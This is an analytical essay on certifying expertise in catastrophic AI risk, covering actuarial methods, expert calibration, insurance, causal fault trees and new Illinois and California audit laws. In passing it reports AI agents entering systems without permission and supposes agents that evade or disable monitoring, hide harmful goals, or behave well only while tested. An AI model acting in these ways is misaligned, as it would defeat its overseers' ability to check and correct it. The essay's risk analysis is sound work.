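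Neonatal intensive care nurses meet both conditions. Some could recognise a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, although they could not at first explain how. Long-term political forecasters do not meet both conditions, and the experts in a study by Philip Tetlock did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Even skilled people have trouble in unfamiliar situations. Kahneman and Klein cite firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus among researchers since the 1990s that expertise develops only when conditions like these two are met.

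Different parts of actuarial work meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| Task | When the actuary learns the result | How regular the surroundings are |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing car insurance | Mostly within a few years | Many similar claims and gradual change |
| Reserving for liability claims | Often after ten years or more | Inflation, laws and court awards change in the meantime |
| Estimating how many customers will drop long-term care policies | After decades | Little comparable experience at first |
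| Estimating a 1-in-200-year loss | Probably never: there is an 82% chance of no such loss in a 40-year career | Often unknown |

Actuaries have a good chance of becoming skilled at pricing car insurance, but much less opportunity to learn from liability claims. According to the Actuaries Institute's *UK Unit Urges*, a British taskforce on reserving warned in 2006 that people are most overconfident where feedback is slow, and that this applied to reserving. Actuaries get almost no feedback when they estimate a 1-in-200-year loss.

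A review that Kahneman and Klein cite includes insurance analysts among the professionals with real expertise. But an analyst can earn that reputation by judging thousands of ordinary risks. Kahneman and Klein think it normal for professionals to be expert at some of their tasks and not others. A professional's confidence does not reveal which tasks those are, because people often feel equally sure of good and bad intuitions.

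Actuaries can reply that they calculate rather than rely on intuition, and formulas do beat human judgment when the clues are weak, mainly because they apply the same rule every time. Lenders use formulas to predict which borrowers will default, even though most borrowers repay. But they have many similar loans to learn from and soon find out which ones went bad. According to Kahneman and Klein, a good formula needs similar cases, a measurable result and conditions that are unlikely to change much. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there are no past cases from which to build a formula.

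### Scoring experts on other questions

If nobody can wait for the rare event, an analyst can instead ask experts related questions that already have answers. The best-known way to do this is the classical model, developed by Roger Cooke:

1. The analyst chooses questions from the experts' field whose answers the experts don't know, such as measurements that are about to appear.
2. For each question, every expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the answer is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the high one.
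3. The analyst gives each expert a calibration score, which is higher when the answers fall into these ranges about as often as the expert's probabilities imply.
4. A second score rewards experts for giving narrow ranges. Without it, someone could do well by making every range enormous.
5. The analyst multiplies the scores to decide how much weight each expert gets, and usually gives no weight to those with very poor calibration. The combined estimate then answers the question that nobody can check.

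With 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should average one answer below the low value, nine in each of the two middle ranges, and one above the high value.

| Expert | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect match | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.00 |
| A | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.006 |

Expert B's ranges should have contained 18 of the 20 answers but contained only 12. The score is the approximate probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

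Real experts often resemble B. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. A credential that tested only their knowledge would not have prevented this. The differences between experts do not seem to be due to luck, since researchers who randomly shuffled the experts' answers could not produce differences as large as the real ones.

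Weighting experts by their scores beat a simple average in all but one of the 33 studies. This comparison favours the method because it uses the same questions to set the weights and to test them. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment* reports a fairer comparison, from a study of whether invasive carp could establish themselves in Lake Erie. On questions that had not been used to set the weights, the weighted estimate lost some accuracy but still did better than a simple average.

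The classical model is probably the best way to measure whether experts know the limits of their knowledge, though Hanea and Nane call it fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. But its questions usually test the 5th and 95th percentiles, not the 99.5th. To show with 95% confidence that true answers exceed an expert's 99.5th percentile no more than 0.5% of the time, an analyst would need 598 independent questions with no exceedances. The test of the insurer requires the same number of years. Asking someone 598 questions might be feasible, but they would still all be about things that people can observe.

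### Judging the reasoning instead

An assessor can also ignore the outcome and judge whether the expert used the available evidence, considered alternatives and explained the assumptions. A working party of Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries has tried to make such checks more systematic by proposing a framework for the parts of uncertainty that percentiles leave out. The framework could help a reviewer notice, for example, that an estimate ignores a possible change in the law, an omission that no back-test of past claims would reveal.

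Reasons can be convincing without being good. Kahneman and Klein point out that people become confident when their evidence is consistent, even if it is weak and repetitive. Confident people then present their conclusions more forcefully, and others believe them more than they should. An assessor who gives marks for a coherent argument could therefore reward overconfidence.

In the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training from field tests and interviews, and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt certain. The army could check the assessments against later results, but someone who certified judgment about 1-in-200-year losses in the same way might never discover that the assessments were worthless.

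Consistency is easier to measure, although a consistent candidate can still give the same wrong answer every time. An examiner could give a candidate the same case twice, some weeks apart and with the names changed. If the candidate puts the annual chance of ruin at 1% the first time and 5% the second, at least one answer must be wrong. One study built a statistical model of how each of 29 clinicians diagnosed patients, and the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied, apparently because people apply their own rules inconsistently.

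Peer review can catch arithmetic errors, missing data and assumptions that a colleague would question. In some fields, it can also identify the best people. Firefighters know which captains can stop a fire from spreading because they have seen them do it. Actuaries rarely have comparable evidence about each other's estimates of extreme losses, so they may end up judging reputation or agreement with their own views. Outside specialists, like those on Florida's hurricane commission, can catch errors that a whole profession shares, but they can't supply the missing record of losses.

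### From frequent events to rare ones

Scores on ordinary questions would be enough if people who judged frequent events well also judged rare events well. None of the evidence above shows that they do, and some of it gives reason to doubt it. According to research that Kahneman and Klein cite, weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail. Auditors can be expert at judging figures such as unpaid invoices but much less expert at judging signs of fraud.

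However, these findings compare tasks rather than people. Hail may be harder for everyone to forecast, and the best forecasters of rain may also be the best at hail. If so, an exam on common events could still identify the candidates who are better at judging rare ones, though it could not show that even the best were accurate enough. Researchers could test this by scoring the same forecasters on both rain and hail across many storms. If the same people did best at both, that would support using common events to test judgment about rare events of a familiar kind, but it would be weaker support for using them to test judgment about unprecedented catastrophes.

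The ability to recognise an unfamiliar problem may be more useful for such a catastrophe. Kahneman and Klein regard it as a sign of real expertise, and in Klein's experience engineers and weather forecasters typically refuse to give opinions outside their competence. An examiner could test for it by mixing questions that candidates can answer from the data with questions that they can't, and checking whether they decline to give a precise figure for the second kind. This test would not require any record of catastrophes, and it would penalise candidates for always producing a number, a habit that current exams encourage.

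## What could anyone be examined on about catastrophic AI risk?

An examiner could already set fair questions on how to build a causal model of an AI catastrophe, how to combine uncertain probabilities, and what the available evidence supports. But the examiner couldn't mark a candidate's estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, as with any unprecedented risk. A syllabus would therefore consist mostly of methods, plus some quickly outdated facts about AI systems.

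### Is an AI catastrophe an insurable risk?

Insurers have long used a set of conditions to decide whether they can measure a risk well enough to cover it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces a classic list from 1982 to the first six conditions in this table. Anyone who sets prices from past claims also needs the seventh.

| Condition | False information from a company's chatbot | AI catastrophe |
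|---|---|---|
| Losses are random | Yes | Doubtful |
| Insurers can assess probability and size | Yes, at least partly | No |
| Losses are independent | Often | No |
| The largest loss is bounded | Yes, by the policy limit | No |
| The premium is affordable | Yes | Not for full cover |
| The insured does not choose the loss or take more risk because of the cover | Yes | Doubtful |
| Conditions are stable | Doubtful | No |

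Insurance costs much more when customers' losses are not independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million this year. It expects to pay $100 million. If the losses are independent, it has a better than 99.8% chance of paying no more than $200 million. If all the firms use the same AI model and would all suffer the loss together, the expected payment is still $100 million, but there is a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. The insurer would need to hold 50 times as much money to be safe, and few customers would pay enough to cover the cost of holding it.

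Leung and colleagues regard this shared failure as the only genuinely new insurability problem among the hardest cases they examined. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) hope that insurance will encourage safer AI, but warn that shared components could spread failures across industries and that AI systems' opacity makes their weaknesses hard to assess.

A policy limit can cap the insurer's loss without limiting the harm. If a catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring this year and would cause $1 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $1 billion. An insurer with a $50 million limit expects to pay only $50,000. A premium that is fair to the insurer could therefore give a company's directors almost no information about the danger to everyone else.

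Losses may also not be random, because a developer decides how much risk to take and an AI system with harmful goals might wait to act until people could no longer stop it. Conditions change too. In a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND, access to a language model made little difference to teams planning a biological attack. That finding applies to the models RAND tested. Models have become much more capable since then, so a candidate who memorised it as a general fact about AI would be badly informed two years later.

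### What insurers cover

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mainly what insurers had published about them. They sorted the 1,430 combinations as follows:

| Insurer's public position | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expressly covers the threat | 243 | 17.0% |
| Silent: neither clearly covers nor excludes it | 127 | 8.9% |
| Excludes it | 91 | 6.4% |
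| Not applicable, or no clear position | 969 | 67.8% |

The first figure is an upper limit because the study counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, regardless of the contract's terms. Under a silent policy, payment may depend on a dispute over whether the AI system caused the loss or was merely involved.

The list of threats includes rogue AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own by using other software) and AI "worms" that spread between systems. But the insurance for these threats is too limited to cover a catastrophe. The study gives limits of $25 million at Armilla and $50 million at AIUC, two firms that specialise in AI insurance.

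The number of insurance products covering a threat isn't a good guide to how common it is either. A companion study compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the world changes, but it had no recorded incidents. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

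### Claims and capability tests

Good claims data would support a syllabus on ordinary AI errors, but little is public. None of the AI insurance products in the study had public figures on how its claims developed over time. Armilla and AIUC had been selling cover for less than two years, and Munich Re, which has insured AI performance since 2018, does not publish its losses for that business. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes AI cover as early and inconsistent, and suggests that insurers report it separately to regulators, as they do for cyber insurance. In a few years, examiners could use such reports to learn how often chatbots give costly advice, but not how often AI systems cause catastrophes.

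Capability evaluations, which test what an AI model can do, are more relevant. An evaluator might measure whether a model can find a flaw in software or help with a dangerous laboratory procedure. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that the resulting score is an input to a risk estimate, not the estimate itself. It doesn't show who would misuse the capability, what they would attack or whether the defences would hold.

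One of their co-authors, Malcolm Murray, has tried to bridge this gap for cyberattacks. He showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that an AI model could solve, then asked how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete a particular step of an attack. This turns a test score into a probability that a risk model can use. But the probability is still the experts' opinion, so its accuracy depends on how well they judge attacks they have not seen.

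### What near misses can show

In 2026, developers disclosed several cases in which AI agents had entered real computer systems without permission, some during cybersecurity tests. None caused a catastrophe. People could disagree about whether all of them were near misses, because that depends on whether each could have caused one.

Near misses are very useful for refuting claims that something can't happen. If a developer's risk assessment assumes that agents cannot leave a test environment, a single escape disproves that assumption. An incident can also reveal a step that nobody had included in the risk model, or show that a safeguard failed when people needed it.

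They are much worse at showing how likely a catastrophe is. As an approximation for small probabilities,

chance of a catastrophe per year = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe

Suppose there are five near misses a year. The annual risk of catastrophe is about 5% if one near miss in 100 would become a catastrophe, but about 1 in 200,000 if only one in a million would. Nobody has observed that fraction, only the number of near misses. Ten independent near misses without a catastrophe would show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of each becoming one is no more than about 26%.

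The count can also mislead. Developers who monitor their agents more closely will find more incidents, so a rising count may reflect better detection. Developers also change their safeguards after an incident, which makes older cases less representative. Some catastrophes might have no smaller version to count. A successful attack with an AI-designed pathogen could be the first such use of AI that anyone notices.

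An examiner could give candidates a report on a near miss and ask which assumptions the incident refutes, which safeguards worked and where the outcome depended on luck. A weak candidate might infer from the absence of a catastrophe that the safeguards work, or from an alarming incident that a catastrophe is imminent.

### From hazard to harm

Touzet and colleagues propose causal risk models, which engineers already use for nuclear power and aviation. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that promotes AI risk management, so they have an interest in the approach. It has five main steps:

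1. Name the hazard or the event that starts the scenario.
2. List the conditions that must already hold.
3. Set out the later events in causal order, including human actions and the points where safeguards could fail.
4. State the harm.
5. Estimate the probability of each event given the earlier ones, and the severity of the harm.

The analyst can find these events by working in either direction. An event tree starts from one event, such as the release of a dangerous model, and branches according to what happens next. A fault tree starts from the harm and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

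Suppose an agent can do serious damage only if it gets into an outside system and monitoring then fails to stop it. The agent has a 5% chance of getting in with a stolen password and a 3% chance of getting in through a software flaw, and monitoring fails 10% of the time. If these events are independent, the agent gets in 7.85% of the time and does serious damage about 0.8% of the time. Halving the monitoring failure rate would halve the risk, while eliminating the software flaw would reduce it by only about 36%. A fault tree like this is useful for choosing between safeguards even if the percentages are rough.

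But an agent skilled enough to get in may also be good at evading monitoring. If monitoring fails half the time against such agents, the chance of serious damage is about 3.9%, five times the first answer. Touzet and colleagues criticise published estimates of AI risk for not adequately accounting for such dependencies. They recommend Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it.

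For misuse of AI, they quote a simple formula by Wisakanto and colleagues:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)

The table uses invented estimates for one year. Each range from low to high is meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true probability.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous capability exists | 20% | 40% | 80% |
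| Someone misuses it, if it exists | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| A catastrophe occurs, if someone misuses it | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |
| All three | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100 |

The range for the product covers a factor of 2,500, compared with at most 25 for any single step. The extreme results require all three estimates to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and spread evenly around the middle values on a logarithmic scale, a 90% range for the product runs from about 1 in 54,000 to 1 in 460, which is still a factor of more than 100. Analysts usually calculate such ranges by Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each step, multiplies the values, and repeats the process thousands of times.

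If the same expert supplied all three estimates, the wider range may be more realistic, since someone who underestimates how easily people could misuse AI may also underestimate how much harm they could do. Multiplying the estimates in the middle column gives 1 in 5,000, but the average of the possible answers is about 1 in 1,800, even if the errors are independent, because the high values pull it up. A board that wants the expected harm needs the average. An examiner could mark this calculation as strictly as any question on car insurance.

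Wisakanto and colleagues prefer broad likelihood bands to precise figures for unprecedented events. Broad bands avoid false precision, but an estimate this uncertain would still cover several of them.

### Writing catastrophes and pricing them

A causal chain gives the risk of one scenario, so an estimate of the total risk depends on whether the analyst has thought of the others. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) offers a method for finding and pricing these other scenarios. It sorts catastrophic events into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined.

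They start from a US Treasury exercise for terrorism insurance. It described a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday, with a light wind from the southwest. Insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical treatment, although no such attack had ever happened.

Carpenter and colleagues would turn this into a regular process for AI:

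1. An agency writes a detailed account of a catastrophe, with its actors, events and causes.
2. A separate group of underwriters (people who decide what an insurer should charge for a risk) estimates its probability and the loss it would cause.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the estimates for imagined and observed events.
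5. It publishes the account and the new estimates.
6. It writes another account, and the process repeats.

The underlying model separates frequency from severity, as actuaries do. It multiplies the expected number of events per year by the average loss from each to get the expected annual loss. If observed AI accidents occur twice a year and cost $50 million each, the expected annual loss is $100 million. Including an imagined catastrophe with a 1-in-1,000 annual chance and a $1 trillion loss would add $1 billion to that figure.

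An analyst who relies only on experience would estimate $100 million instead of $1.1 billion. One who casually accounts for a share π of the imagined risk would still underestimate the total by (1 − π) × λ × ξ. If π is 20%, the shortfall is $800 million.

This calculation treats the underwriters' estimates as correct. If the true probability of the imagined catastrophe is one in a million, the total should be $101 million, and the analyst who ignored the catastrophe was much closer. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for such events cannot be checked against reality. Their model allows for errors in the estimated losses but assumes that the errors average zero. That would be unlikely if all the underwriters had learned from the same textbooks.

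The two groups stay apart so that the underwriters can be sceptical. Someone who has spent weeks writing a disaster scenario may come to think it likely, and a vivid story can impress anyone. Underwriters who had no part in writing it are freer to say that its probability is close to zero, so the separation can limit exaggerated fear as well as complacency.

But its benefit depends on the underwriters' judgment. When Carpenter and colleagues analyse exaggerated stories, they assume that underwriters make smaller errors about larger calamities. Experts get the least feedback about the largest losses, so the opposite seems at least as plausible. The Treasury's exercise is also only a partial precedent, because the Treasury mainly asked insurers what the attack would cost, not how likely it was.

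Details create a further difficulty. The chance of a bomb at one exact place and time is almost zero, so underwriters have to price a wider class of similar attacks. Someone must decide what counts as similar, and two overlapping classes would count the same risk twice. Real catastrophes may also arrive in clusters or set each other off, while the basic model treats them as independent. And publishing a scenario may give ideas to attackers, or show a misaligned AI system which actions people are watching for. ("Misaligned" means that a system's goals differ from those its developers or users intended.)

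The process could be examined in two papers. In one, candidates would write a scenario, and examiners would check that each event follows from earlier ones and that a different action at some point would have prevented the harm. In the other, candidates would estimate the risk from scenarios written by someone else, and examiners could mark whether they noticed dependencies and overlaps.

### Do actuaries' tools carry over?

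*Actuarial Judgment Elevated* (2026), an opinion article in the Society of Actuaries magazine *The Actuary*, describes misalignment as model risk, "a risk the profession is uniquely equipped to manage". It argues that validation and peer review are already used to keep a model directed at the right objective. Its best argument is about accountability, because an actuarial body can punish an actuary who signs off on a model's work but can't punish the model.

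*Insights*, an article on AI risk by Liu and Young, a consulting actuary and an analyst, likewise treats validation, governance and accountability as a strong foundation. It cites a study that found about 11 problems per AI-generated code submission and about six per human-written one. Actuaries can use such data to estimate the cost of software failures.

In Drabik's *Insurance for AI?*, an interview published by the Casualty Actuarial Society, Armilla's founder Karthik Ramakrishnan says that managing AI risk overlaps with an actuary's education in many ways. He sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in attracting actuaries to the field. He also says predicting how a model will fail requires a lot of data. His main example is an AI system that adds a zero to a $10,000 claim, an error other people can find by checking the claim. His case is convincing for such mistakes, but it doesn't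 follow that the same training is enough for catastrophes.

Misalignment resembles model risk in one respect. An insurer's model may minimise claims costs while treating some customers badly, because its designers chose the wrong objective. But an insurer's pricing formula doesn't behave differently because someone is validating it, whereas a capable AI system might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. A series of good results would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than it is for an ordinary model. An actuary who treated misalignment as just another form of model risk could trust validation too much.

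The more general objection is that an exam would certify shared assumptions as knowledge. Suppose the syllabus teaches that a model is safe if it fails certain capability tests. Candidates would learn this to pass, and companies would hire them to check each other's work. If the tests missed a dangerous capability, every reviewer might approve the same model for the same reason. Shared lapse assumptions misled long-term care insurers in much the same way.

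Touzet and colleagues give two reasons to expect this problem with AI. People tend to trust numbers too much, especially precise ones. And a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, can be so persuasive that nobody looks for failures it doesn't cover. Carpenter and colleagues want varied teams to write scenarios, partly because people with the same background tend to imagine the same disasters.

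Actuaries can answer that people without credentials share assumptions too, and that a syllabus at least puts the assumptions in writing, where critics can challenge them. This is a good reason to publish a syllabus but not to award marks for agreeing with it. Where experts disagree, an examiner should give candidates two rival models and ask what evidence would favour each. Candidates could then show that they understand an assumption without having to accept it.

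### A possible syllabus

The table separates what examiners could treat as settled from what they would have to present as disputed, and from what nobody yet knows.

| Subject | Settled | Disputed | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Conditional probability, dependence, combining ranges | Whether precise probabilities are useful for unprecedented events | A record for checking estimates of AI catastrophe |
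| Causal models | How to build fault trees and event trees | Which pathways matter most | A complete list of pathways |
| AI systems | How developers train and test them; documented failures | How far test results predict behaviour elsewhere | A reliable way to verify a system's goals |
| Capability evaluations | What a particular test measured | How to turn a score into a probability of harm | Data linking scores to catastrophes |
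| Incidents | The confirmed facts of disclosed cases | Which ones could have become catastrophes | A full count of near misses |
| Expert judgment | How to elicit estimates and test calibration | Whose estimates deserve the most weight | Proof of skill at judging AI catastrophes |
| Safeguards | What a particular safeguard is designed to stop | How well it works against a capable AI system | Failure rates in real catastrophes |
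| Severity | How to estimate losses in a specified scenario | How well society would respond | Losses from a comparable event |

The entries in the "settled" column are enough for a demanding exam, but many of them aren't specific to AI. An engineer might already know most of the first two rows, while few actuaries or bank directors would know the third. Examiners would need to update the facts about AI systems much more often than actuarial bodies revise their textbooks, since the results of testing an AI system can become obsolete within a year.

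The level of risk society should accept doesn't belong in any of these columns. Touzet and colleagues leave that choice to democratic deliberation. Examiners could ask candidates to explain who would bear a risk and who would benefit from it, but a professional body has no special authority to decide how much risk the public should tolerate.

Existing qualifications cover only a small part of this syllabus. GARP's Risk and AI certificate tests candidates on how AI models work, the risks of using them, ethics, and the governance of data and models. The Casualty Actuarial Society's predictive analytics requirement tests whether candidates can build and assess statistical models. Both help prepare someone to question an AI developer's technical staff, but catastrophic risk is at most a side topic in either.

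An exam on catastrophic risk could give candidates a fictional developer's causal model, a set of evaluation results and a report of a near miss. The model might leave out a possibility that the near miss suggests, such as an agent disabling its own monitoring. Candidates would have to find the omission, recalculate the risk as a range and tell the board which figures rest only on opinion. Examiners could mark the answers without knowing the true probability of a catastrophe.

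## What would a profession of AI risk need besides an exam?

An actuary can influence an insurer because the law reserves a task for actuaries, a regulator reads the result, and a professional body can take away the actuary's title. A specialist in catastrophic AI risk would need similar support. By October 2026, Illinois and California had passed laws on auditing AI developers. These laws provide some of that support, but none requires anyone to pass an exam or estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

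### The new audit laws

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. Illinois is the only one of the three to require independent audits.

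The audits apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control.

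California passed two related laws in September 2026. One creates a public registry of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The other lets a state agency designate "independent verification organizations" with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Large developers hire an independent auditor every year | Anyone who audits the AI controls needed to comply with state law must register | A state agency sets criteria for designating expert organizations |
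| Timing | From 2028 | From 2029 | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| Does it make developers hire an auditor? | Yes | No | No |
| Competence | The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting with frontier safety specialists | The audit team must together have the necessary knowledge and skills | The agency must consider whether the organization has enough technical expertise |
| Exam | None | None | None |
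| Main sanction | Fines for the developer | Removal of the auditor from the registry | Loss of the designation |

Other measures are promises or plans. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, the news agency ANI reported. Embedded evaluators could learn more than an auditor who visits once a year, but the company can ask them to leave. Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. In 2025 the British government published a roadmap for a profession of AI assurance, meaning independent checks on AI systems. It planned to start with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework.

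### An awarding body and its standards

Of these, California's registry most resembles a list of qualified people, but only loosely. To register, an auditor must pay a fee and provide its contact details, its operating procedures, any certifications it holds and a description of up to 500 words. The state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

A body that awarded credentials would need income that developers could not threaten to withdraw. If the exams cost $5 million a year to run and 500 people took them, each candidate would have to pay $10,000 to cover the cost. Most would need an employer to pay, and the most likely employers are the developers and the firms that audit them. A compulsory levy on developers would be better. Illinois can charge fees that make large developers share the cost of administering its AI law, and a similar levy could fund an awarding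 body.

Making the content of the exams independent is harder, because the developers employ many of the experts and hold much of the evidence. The working groups that advise California's agency must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes an earlier plan to give the work to a separate commission of industry experts, academics and public officials. Legislators dropped the commission before passing the law.

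The profession would also need standards of practice. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". California requires widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which leaves open the possibility that none exist. Ordinary auditing standards cover how to collect and document evidence, but not how to tell whether a model is behaving well only because it has detected that it is being tested.

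A standard of practice for AI risk could require a specialist to:

- identify the evidence for each step in a causal model, and the steps that rest on opinion alone
- show how the result changes if the steps are not independent
- record serious disagreement among the experts consulted
- list the changes that would make the assessment out of date, such as further training or access to new tools.

Specialists could follow such a standard, and a panel could check that they had, without anyone agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe.

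### What a signature would mean

In Illinois, the lead auditor must sign the audit report and certify its results. This resembles an actuary's opinion on an insurer's reserves, but the auditor has the easier task of certifying whether the developer has substantially complied with the law.

Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards once a model succeeds in 50% of simulated attacks on power stations. A new model succeeds in 45%, so the developer releases it without the extra safeguards. An auditor can truthfully certify that the developer followed its framework, even if a model with a 45% success rate is extremely dangerous. The auditor can recommend better procedures for complying with the law, but does not have to give an opinion on whether 50% is a sensible threshold.

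California's legislators moved in the same direction with SB 813. A draft of the bill defined an audit as a check on whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final version refers only to the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. Auditors can check these much more reliably, but a developer could have excellent controls and still be wrong about what its model will do.

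A reserved role for AI would have to address the risk itself. Before a major release or training run, a qualified person could sign one of three opinions: that the evidence supports the developer's claim that the risk is acceptable, that it does not, or that nobody can tell. The law would need to specify what happens after the third opinion, because it will often be the honest one. The signature achieves little if directors can treat that opinion as permission to continue, but the signatory will be under great pressure not to give it if it always stops the project.

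Illinois audits happen once a year, and a developer might release several models between them. The developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, but the law does not require a named expert to sign them.

### Dismissal, reporting and discipline

To protect auditors' independence, Illinois bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars auditor fees that depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and the audit rules don't require it to explain why it replaced one. Legislators could copy the insurance rule under which an insurer and its departing actuary both tell the regulator about their disagreements.

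An early version of California's AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version is weaker and only bars an individual from seeking or accepting such a job while working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer later therefore has a reason to be lenient during the audit.

Employees who raise concerns have more protection. Illinois prohibits retaliation against staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally, update the employee every month, and give officers and directors a summary every quarter, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). These summaries could make it hard for directors to claim that they weren't told about a problem. In California, employees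 covered by the state's frontier AI law can sue over retaliation and recover their legal costs, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

Protecting people who speak up is different from requiring them to. Illinois places the duty to report on the developer, which has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if it discovers an imminent danger to life. Most of the listed incidents involve actual harm. The exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer might not count as a critical safety incident.

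A British insurer's chief actuary must tell the regulator anything it would expect to know, but an AI developer's auditor has no equivalent duty. The auditor gives its report to the developer, which sends a redacted copy to the state within 30 days. Officials can ask to see more, but the developer can still redact material to protect trade secrets or security. An AI risk specialist would need the same duty as the actuary, along with legal permission to reveal confidential information.

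Illinois does give officials one source of early information. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, usually every three months. An official who read these summaries regularly might notice a danger before a model's release.

Discipline is the least developed part. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for a developer with only $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.6% of that revenue. California can remove an auditor from its registry after giving notice and a chance to correct the problem. But the registered auditor can be a firm, so an employee responsible for bad work could apparently move to another registered firm. Accountants are an exception, because California passes complaints about them to the state board that licenses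 them. AI safety specialists, unlike accountants, don't belong to a profession that can punish individuals.

### Giving an insurer money at stake

Another way to make someone answer for a judgment about risk is to require developers to buy insurance. An insurer that underestimates the risk then stands to lose its own money. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, bases such a proposal on American nuclear power. It has four parts:

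1. The developer pays for catastrophic harm whether or not it was at fault.
2. Victims can claim only from the developer, which makes the insurer's total exposure easier to predict.
3. The law caps the amount, because unlimited cover would be too expensive. Trout thinks that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would reduce how much developers do, without making them more careful.
4. The developer must carry insurance for this liability.

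Insurance matters because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. It could halve this risk by spending $50 million a year.

| Who bears the loss | Expected loss per year | Saved by halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected | $1 billion | $500 million |
| The developer, without insurance | $20 million | $10 million |
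| An insurer covering $200 billion | $200 million | $100 million |

The uninsured developer would spend $50 million on the safety measure to save only $10 million, so it has no financial reason to act. If it must buy insurance at a fair price, the measure lowers its premium by $100 million and pays for itself. The directors also see a large bill every year instead of a remote possibility of ruin. Trout expects this to be especially useful because the most successful developers are likely to be those that underestimated the risk most.

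But the incentive depends on the insurer's estimate. If the insurer thinks the risk is 1 in 100,000, it will charge about $2 million, and halving the risk will save the developer only $1 million. An insurer with money at stake has a reason to study the risk carefully, but it still lacks a record of losses.

Nuclear insurers dealt with their own lack of records by modelling the causes of accidents and sending specialised engineers to inspect plants. One pool, American Nuclear Insurers, provides all the liability cover, so insurers can't compete by ignoring dangers. The utilities also own a mutual insurer, which requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that carries out its own inspections. When one utility ignored warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief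 operating officer lost their jobs.

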